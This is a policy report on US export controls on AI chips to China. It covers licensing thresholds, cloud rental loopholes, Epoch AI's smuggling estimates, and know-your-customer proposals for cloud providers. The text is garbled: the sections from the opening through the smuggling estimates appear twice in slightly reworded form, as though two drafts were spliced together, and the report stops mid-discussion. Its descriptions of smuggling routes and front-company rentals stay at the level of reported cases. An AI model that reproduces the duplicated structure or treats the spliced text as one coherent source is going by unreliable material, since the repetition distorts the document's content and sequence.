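# Alternatives to exporting AI chips to China: cloud rental, tiered country controls and trade-linked chip licensing

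## How US chip controls on China work and how chips get past them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time officials have refused licences by default. AI chips are processors, usually from the American company Nvidia, that perform the enormous number of multiplications needed to train or run an AI model. The computing power they provide, whether to an owner or a renter, is called compute.

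Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or tried several alternatives to a plain ban. Chinese customers can rent computing power from chips that stay in another country. The US government can sort countries or orders into tiers with different allowances, or license sales in return for money, investment or trade concessions. All of these are either exceptions to the existing export controls or extensions of them.

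### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It began the chip controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), giving mainly military reasons. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. It controlled the chips themselves, not only sales to the armed forces, because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian and military research. Under that policy, a seller often cannot tell what a product is for. Alternatives that admit some Chinese users and exclude others face the same problem, because they depend on telling those users apart.

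Some commenters on the 2022 rule told BIS that American firms reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, and that the controls had helped Chinese suppliers. BIS responded to both points in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It acknowledged that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap, but said such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. Both concerns are reasons to consider measures less strict than a ban.

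BIS reviews applications for a licence, which is permission for a particular export, under one of two standards. It either applies a presumption of denial, refusing unless there is a strong reason to approve, or uses case-by-case review, deciding each application on its merits. Nearly all controlled AI chips bound for China faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when BIS moved one class of them to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rules often refer to China as part of Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo.

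BIS can also restrict named buyers through its Entity List, which covers organisations that officials have specific grounds to think act against US security or foreign policy. These organisations may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and seven national supercomputing centres.

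### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence is a matter of arithmetic. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS set out most recently in a February 2025 correction to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies.

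Nvidia advertises its H100, the chip commonly used as a unit of computing power, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The University of Tübingen's *H100* (2026) explains, in a specification table for its own cluster, that the asterisk on this figure means "with sparsity", a shortcut for data that contain many zeros, and that the figure halves without it. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion. That rate already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so it includes the formula's factor of 2. Multiplying it by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, usually rounded to 15,800.

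The H100 gets the same score at 16 bits, because it performs half as many operations per second (989.5 trillion) at twice the bit length. At 64 bits it performs only 67 trillion per second and would score 4,288, but BIS uses the highest score a chip can reach.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips, since a buyer could otherwise wire together many chips that each fall just under the threshold. BIS divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres to get its performance density. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls under the strictest control if its density is 5.92 or more, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less.

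Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute that one Nvidia H100 would supply. The research group Epoch AI converts other chips by their rated speed at 8-bit operations, so 400 of Nvidia's older A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents. The unit is useful but limited, because a chip's rated speed can differ from its speed in practice.

### From October 2022 to January 2025

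Under the first version of the threshold, in 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it calculated fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The threshold did not cover chips with slower connections, however fast they calculated. A year later, BIS reported that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

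The October 2023 rule replaced the connection speed criterion with total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also created a lower band of chips that exporters could send to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days, an early use of tiers within the controls.

BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau, because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. The requirement now covered many more countries that raised security or missile-proliferation concerns or were under an arms embargo (Country Group D:5), except for close partners. BIS presumed approval for most of the added countries. It presumed denial, wherever the chips were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another D:5 country.

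In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this headquarters test had been in force since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*, another law firm's note, reports that data centres that may have received chips covered by the test without a valid licence may keep using them until BIS gives further notice.

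In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers and extended the licence requirement for the strongest chips worldwide. BIS stopped enforcing the framework four months later.

### Chips made in Taiwan, chips for rent

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan, so the chip can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. Under the 2022 version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip falls under US rules if it meets two tests. First, the chip must exceed the performance threshold and either be the direct product of certain American technology or software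 or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, someone in the transaction must know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is. The 2023 rule extended the second test to further countries.

The controls therefore depend heavily on what a factory knows about its customer. In 2023 BIS told chipmakers to treat an order as suspect if it came from a company with a Chinese parent and the product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). By January 2025 BIS had reversed the burden of proof. A factory must now presume that any chip it makes with an advanced process is above the export-control threshold and meant for a data centre, unless a designer BIS trusts vouches for the chip's performance or the transistor count is low enough to rule that out.

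A customer who rents compute sends data and instructions to a data centre over a network and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), an advisory opinion on cloud computing, addressed this arrangement years before the US restricted AI chip exports to China. According to a later BIS opinion, it concluded that selling computing capacity falls outside the export rules because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

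In 2023 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined the consequences of BIS's reading, in which the exporter is the customer who sends material to the data centre, and the cloud company exports nothing. Controls on goods, their uses and their users don't apply to cloud rental, since they cover only physical items, software and technology. That left only the limits on "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, who may not knowingly support foreign military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If a French company rented out a data centre in Indonesia and no U.S. person took part in the sale, the US government had no authority over the deal. Providers also had no duty to find out who their customers were, so it was seldom possible to show that they had knowingly given such support.

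One comment on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries. In 2023 BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies what rules would be feasible, but it did not settle the matter then. As a result, from November 2023 a Chinese company's subsidiary in Southeast Asia needed a licence to buy an H100, with a presumption of denial, but a locally owned data centre nearby could buy the chip and rent it to that subsidiary. Chinese firms made wide use of such rentals. US controls still generally permitted them in April 2026, subject to limits on end uses and checks against sanctions lists, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling.

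### What leaks under a ban

A ban, or any policy that might replace it, can be judged by how much compute it lets Chinese developers use and how much leaks to users it is meant to exclude.

Compute leaks through diversion and disguised access. Diversion moves a chip from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one. In disguised access, the chip stays where it is, and the user hides its identity by renting through a front company or from a permitted customer who resells access. Whether a rental counts as leakage depends on the policy. The rules allowed a Chinese firm to rent chips openly in Malaysia in 2024, so such a firm had little reason to hide its identity, but a policy that restricts rentals would give it a reason to do so.

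By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI used two methods, one starting from chips that leave the legal supply chain and the other from chips on sale inside China.

The first method starts with a list of alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a student with six chips, while two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, the US Justice Department accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages imply that at least half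 of the $2.5 billion did. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 unaccounted for were diverted.

It then discounts for false or exaggerated allegations and scales up for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version of the sum shows which step matters:

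- Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everyone else, or 191,000.
- Epoch AI's middle value for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which brings the total to about 153,000.
- If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the true figure is about 610,000. If a tenth does, it is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths does, 190,000.

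Epoch AI's full simulation of this route gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so almost all of the spread comes from the detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI took the rate's middle value from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives its upper limit as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips that year, and added a margin for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 and an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

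The published figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, and averaging narrows the range. That narrowing is justified if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but they may not be, since some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 could be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published range.

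Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. I don't think the agreement is strong evidence, though, because both later estimates borrow from the think tank's model.

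## How US chip controls on China work and how chips get past them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time the default has been to refuse one. An AI chip is a processor, usually from the American company Nvidia, that does the enormous number of multiplications needed to train or run an AI model. The computing power these chips supply, whether to their owner or to someone who rents them, is called compute.

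Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or tried several alternatives to a plain ban. Chinese customers can rent computing power from chips that stay in another country. The US government can sort countries or orders into tiers with different allowances, or license sales in return for money, investment or trade concessions. Each of these is an exception to the existing export controls or an extension of them.

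### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It began the chip controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), citing mainly military reasons. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. It controlled the chips themselves, not only sales to the armed forces, because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian and military research, so a seller often cannot tell what a product is for. Any alternative that admits some Chinese users and excludes others has the same problem, because it depends on telling them apart.

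Some commenters on the 2022 rule told BIS that American firms reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, and that the controls had helped China's own suppliers. In a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS conceded that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap, but held that economic concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. The commenters' concerns are both reasons to look for a policy short of a ban.

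A licence is permission for a particular export, and BIS judges applications by one of two main standards. It either refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve (a presumption of denial) or decides each application on its merits (case-by-case review). BIS applied a presumption of denial to most controlled AI chips bound for China until January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rules often refer to China as part of Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo.

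BIS can also restrict specific buyers through its Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Organisations are listed because officials have specific grounds to think they act against US security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments adds an organisation by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and seven national supercomputing centres.

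### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence is largely a matter of arithmetic. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS restated in a February 2025 correction to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which the industry counts as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies.

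Nvidia's H100, now the common unit for measuring AI computing power, has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. *H100* (2026), the University of Tübingen's specification page for its own cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a shortcut for data that contain many zeros, and that the figure halves without it. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion. That rate already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so it includes the 2 in the formula. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832.

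The 16-bit figures give the same score because the H100 runs at half the speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second, but the bit length is doubled. At 64 bits the chip performs only 67 trillion operations per second and would score 4,288, but BIS uses the highest score a chip can reach.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, so the H100 is more than three times over it. A second test covers smaller chips, because a buyer could otherwise wire together many chips that each fall just under the threshold. BIS divides the TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimetres to get the chip's performance density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls under the strictest control if its performance density is 5.92 or more, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less.

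Analysts total different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the amount of compute one Nvidia H100 would supply. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips by their speed at 8-bit operations, so 400 of Nvidia's older A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents. A chip's rated speed can differ from its performance in practice, which limits the unit's usefulness.

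### From October 2022 to January 2025

The first version of the threshold, in 2022, required a licence only for chips that both calculated fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. A chip with slower connections needed no licence, however fast it calculated. A year later BIS reported that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

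The October 2023 rule stopped using connection speed as a criterion and introduced total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also made early use of tiers within the controls by letting exporters send a lower band of chips to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau because it had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. It added many countries that raised security or missile-proliferation concerns or were under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), leaving out close partners. BIS presumed approval for most of the added countries, but presumed denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another D:5 country, even if the chips were going elsewhere.

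In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023 and remained fully in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, notes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* that data centres that may have received chips covered by the test without a valid licence need not stop using them until BIS gives further notice.

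In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2025 it extended the licence requirement for the strongest chips to all countries through the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the framework.

### Chips made in Taiwan, chips for rent

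The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan, so the chip can be shipped to China without passing through the United States. BIS claims authority over such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. Under the version BIS wrote for advanced computing in 2022, a foreign-made chip falls under US rules if it meets two conditions. First, the chip must exceed the performance threshold and either be the direct product of certain American technology or software or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the exporter must know that the chip, or a computer it will go into, is going to China. The 2023 rule added the further countries to the second condition.

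Much therefore depends on what a factory knows about its customer. In 2023 BIS told chipmakers to be suspicious if a company with a Chinese parent ordered a product with more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025 BIS had reversed the burden of proof. A factory must now presume that any chip it makes with an advanced process is above the threshold and meant for a data centre, unless a designer BIS trusts vouches for the chip's performance or the transistor count is low enough to rule it out.

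A customer who rents compute sends data and instructions to a data centre over a network and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) addressed cloud computing in an advisory opinion years before it set out to keep AI chips from China. According to a later BIS opinion, it concluded that selling computing capacity falls outside the export rules because the provider ships no controlled goods, software or technology to the user.

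In 2023, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined the consequences of BIS's interpretation that the cloud customer is the exporter and the cloud company exports nothing. Controls on goods, their uses and their users did not apply to the cloud company, because they covered only physical items, software and technology. The only remaining controls were limits on "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, who may not knowingly support foreign military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If a French company rented out a data centre in Indonesia and no American took part in the sale, these limits did not apply. Providers also had no duty to identify their customers, which made it hard to prove that they knew what they were supporting.

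One comment on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries. In 2023 BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies what rules would be feasible, but it did not settle the matter then. As a result, from November 2023 a locally owned data centre in Southeast Asia could buy an H100 and rent it to a Chinese company's local subsidiary, even though the subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chip itself and BIS presumed it would deny one. Chinese firms made wide use of such rentals. According to Epoch AI, US controls still generally permitted them in April 2026, subject to limits on end uses and checks against sanctions lists.

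### What leaks under a ban

A ban, or any policy that might replace it, can be judged by how much compute it lets Chinese developers use and how much leaks to users it is meant to exclude.

Compute leaks in two ways. Diversion moves chips from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one. Disguised access leaves the chips in place but hides who is using them, because the user rents through a front company or from a permitted customer who resells access. Whether a rental counts as leakage depends on the policy. In 2024, the controls generally allowed a Chinese firm to rent chips openly in Malaysia, so it had little need to disguise itself, but it would need to under a policy that restricted renting.

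Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the compute that Chinese companies owned legally at just over 5% of the world's. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate smuggling, one starting from chips that leave the legal supply chain and the other from chips on sale inside China.

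The first method starts with a list of alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a student with six chips, while the two largest make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, the US Justice Department accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's estimate allows for anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 having gone to China.

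It then discounts for false or exaggerated allegations and scales up for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version of the sum shows which step matters:

- Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everyone else, or 191,000.
- Epoch AI's middle value for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which brings the total to about 153,000.
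- If a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the true figure is about 610,000. If a tenth does, it is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths does, 190,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation of this route gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the spread comes from the detection rate. That rate is close to a guess, though evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud informed its middle value. Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

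The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and added a margin for buyers who don't use dealers. With a similar calculation for 2025, this method gives a median of 700,000 and an even wider range, 230,000 to 2.3 million.

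The published estimate is a weighted average of the two, and averaging narrows the range. The narrower range is justified if their errors are independent, but they may not be, because some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 could be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range.

Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both later estimates borrow from the think tank's model.

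Smuggling seems to have tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from newer, faster chips, since the number of chips rose by only two-thirds. Policy probably explains some of the rest. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China legally, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled over the next three months. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall after the government relented in July. Legal access may therefore displace some smuggling, which would support the alternatives in this report, but this is a single episode, and China soon restricted H20 imports itself.

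None of these figures covers disguised rentals. Epoch AI counted only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Diverted hardware leaves traces, such as import records that don't match the racks in a data centre, and one Chinese buyer's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. The only trace of a disguised rental may be the provider's customer records, and CSET found in 2023 that the export rules did not require providers to collect any.

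## The proposal to rent computing power instead of selling chips

In December 2023, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Janet Egan of Harvard advised BIS to leave American clouds open to most Chinese customers and to watch the largest customers closely. BIS had recently asked what rules for remote access would be feasible. Their paper, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), concerns the renting out of raw computing power and storage. The proposal relies on the fact that cloud providers have to meter their customers' use in order to bill them, whereas a chip exporter may not learn what happens to its chips after the sale.

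Heim and Egan took the ban on selling chips as given. They expected that a similar ban on rentals would reduce American providers' market share, strengthen China's push to make its own chips and send customers to countries with fewer rules. Earlier that year, CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* had also advised against cloud controls on China, because they did not look feasible under the law at the time.

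By August 2025 the same reasoning was being applied to chip sales. Nvidia was to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, argued for keeping the chips and charging Chinese customers to use them. Under this proposal, the United States could end access whenever it wanted and bargain at every renewal. American companies would earn money from both the chip and the rental. Customers would also find it harder to pass on computing power to a forbidden user than to pass on a chip.

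### Chips and cloud compared

Heim and Egan compared the two channels on four counts.

| Control over | Chips, once sold | Computing power, while rented |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Covers the first destination only | Provider can refuse customers by location or jurisdiction, if it checks who they are |
| User | Covers the first buyer only | Provider can keep verifying identity and refuse anyone who fails |
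| Use | None | Provider sees how much compute a customer uses, which hints at the size of the project |
| Later changes | None | Provider can limit or stop access at any time |

The last row is the strongest argument for renting. Heim and Egan conceded that governments can punish illegal resale of chips when they find it, and that engineers may one day build usage limits into the chips themselves. But neither gives an exporter a way to switch off a chip in China today. They also noted that a few chips in China are harmless, and that the danger comes from someone gathering many small batches into a cluster. A cloud provider can see in its own records how much compute a customer is accumulating.

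The rows on country and user depend on the quality of the checks. A customer can hide its location with a virtual private network, which makes its traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and a company with a Singapore address may have a parent company in Beijing. The row on use covers less than its heading suggests. A provider can tell that a customer is using a huge amount of computing power, but can't tell from the amount alone whether the customer is a video app or a weapons laboratory.

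### What a provider would check

The know-your-customer scheme comes from a longer paper that the same two researchers published in October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim 2023). They based it on the rules for American banks, which must establish who their customers are and who owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to do the same, but only for customers whose use of compute passes a high threshold.

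For the threshold, they later endorsed a figure from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI: 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. No model had reached it at the time. A provider does not count operations, but it can estimate them from the bill:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The provider knows the chip-hours and the type of chip. It has to guess the chips' utilization, because they spend much of their time waiting for data, and how much depends on the customer's software.

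A customer approaching the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, lists of its directors and senior managers, and details of every beneficial owner (anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it). It would also have to outline what the compute is for and who, if anyone, is subletting it. The provider would check these answers against public registries and tell the government about any customer that fits a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unexplained funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, directors who work with research institutions there, and a request for far more compute than current models need.

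Some customers buy compute gradually, so the provider would also keep a running total and issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access. The government could order a provider to pause or end service to anyone who broke the rules. Organisations on the Entity List would need a licence to buy above the threshold. Other Chinese companies could do so without one, unless the government later saw a reason to exclude them.

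A cloud provider can look for signs of AI training without reading a customer's code or data. One sign is the size of the order. Tim Fist wrote in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024), an analysis for ChinaTalk, that a customer with 20,000 networked H100s is probably not hosting an ordinary website. Heim and Egan listed other signs that distinguish training a model from running one for the public. In training, thousands of chips perform the same operations in step and exchange results at regular intervals, and little data leaves the cluster. A model that serves the public sends a constant stream of answers to many addresses, and demand dips at night. Fist expected that providers would still need more detailed verification to avoid raising false alarms or missing training runs. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it impossible for them to see a customer's data.

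Heim and Egan also wanted some monitoring below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much compute customers in each region were buying. A jump in small Chinese orders could mean someone was splitting up a large project, or that Chinese companies were sending routine work abroad to free their own chips for training.

Egan and Heim thought the scheme would be cheap. Compliance of this kind cost financial institutions in the United States and Canada about $56.7 billion in 2022, but banks have to check every customer. Fewer than a dozen organisations were training models anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which over three years would make the largest runs 8 to 64 times bigger. A threshold fixed in 2023 would by now cover many more customers, while one that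 rose with the industry would exempt models that were alarming a few years earlier. Developers also learn to get the same results from less compute. Egan and Heim therefore wanted officials to review the threshold regularly and raise or lower it as needed.

The history of bank reporting is also a warning about enforcement. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, the number of reports rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported.

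### The January 2024 proposed rule

A few weeks after Heim and Egan's comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its own scheme in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal drew on Biden's order and on one that President Trump signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers who rent American servers. Its official subject was still hacking, so its requirements went less far than Egan and Heim's in some places and further in others.

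The rule would have required American providers to identify every foreign customer, whatever the size of the account. A provider would collect names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, then verify the identity of each foreign customer and its foreign beneficial owners. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to run the same checks, and providers would have to suspend any that persistently failed to do so.

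A second part, on AI, would require providers to tell the Commerce Department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would cover the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft. BIS left the technical definition of such a model to later rules, so providers could not yet tell which training runs they would have to report. Fist also doubted that a French AI laboratory would want an American cloud company, often a direct competitor, recording its training practices.

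The proposed rule gave the government only a slow way to cut customers off. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a single foreign customer or everyone in a given country after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity. In *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024), the law firm Simpson Thacher considered China the likely target of a country-wide restriction, although the proposal did not name it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, and the restriction would lapse after 365 days unless the Commerce Department extended it. A large training run can take about 60 days, so a customer could finish three before the order took effect.

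BIS accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. In March 2025 the text was still a proposal, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A year later, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, said that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. However, the Trump administration has attached customer checks to particular chip licences, including some for the Middle East, according to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

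### What a cut-off can't take back

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model responds. The weights are what the customer paid for, and they fit in a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Once a Chinese company has copied that file to its own computers, it still has the model even if it closes or loses its cloud account.

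The most serious objection to the claim that rental is revocable is that a provider can take back the chips but not anything the customer has already made with them. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. If those rentals ended, both companies would still have the models.

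Cutting off a rental after one training run still denies China most of the computing it would get from buying the chips. RAND's commentary assumes that a buyer replaces its chips every three to four years. A chip that runs for four years supplies about 35,000 hours of computing, and a 60-day training run uses 1,440 of them, or 4%. China would keep the model from that run but lose the remaining hours, which a buyer could use to train more models.

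The customer also needs chips to run that model. Serving many users can take more compute in total than training did, as Heim and Egan noted, so losing its cloud account would quickly hurt a company with millions of users. An intelligence agency with a few hundred analysts could run the same model on a modest number of chips in its own building. A cut-off therefore hurts commercial customers most, though export controls are chiefly meant to prevent military and intelligence uses.

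Heim and Egan's partial answer is to act before training starts. If a company from a country of concern ordered a record amount of compute, the provider would report it and BIS could step in. They were willing to let most other orders through because they expected American laboratories to reach each new generation of models first. Officials would learn what the models could do from those laboratories' safety tests, and could then close the cloud to Chinese customers in time. This plan depends on a comfortable American lead and on the government acting on early test results. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they may finish training before officials decide whether to stop them.

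### Bargaining power, money and intelligence

RAND's commentary treats each rental renewal as a chance to negotiate, whereas chip sales offer one only every three or four years, when chips wear out or fall behind. But according to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, longer than the life of a chip. Renewals are also between a company and its supplier, so the US government can take part only if the law lets it forbid the deal. As of May 2026, according to Tan, it had taken few steps to restrict rentals.

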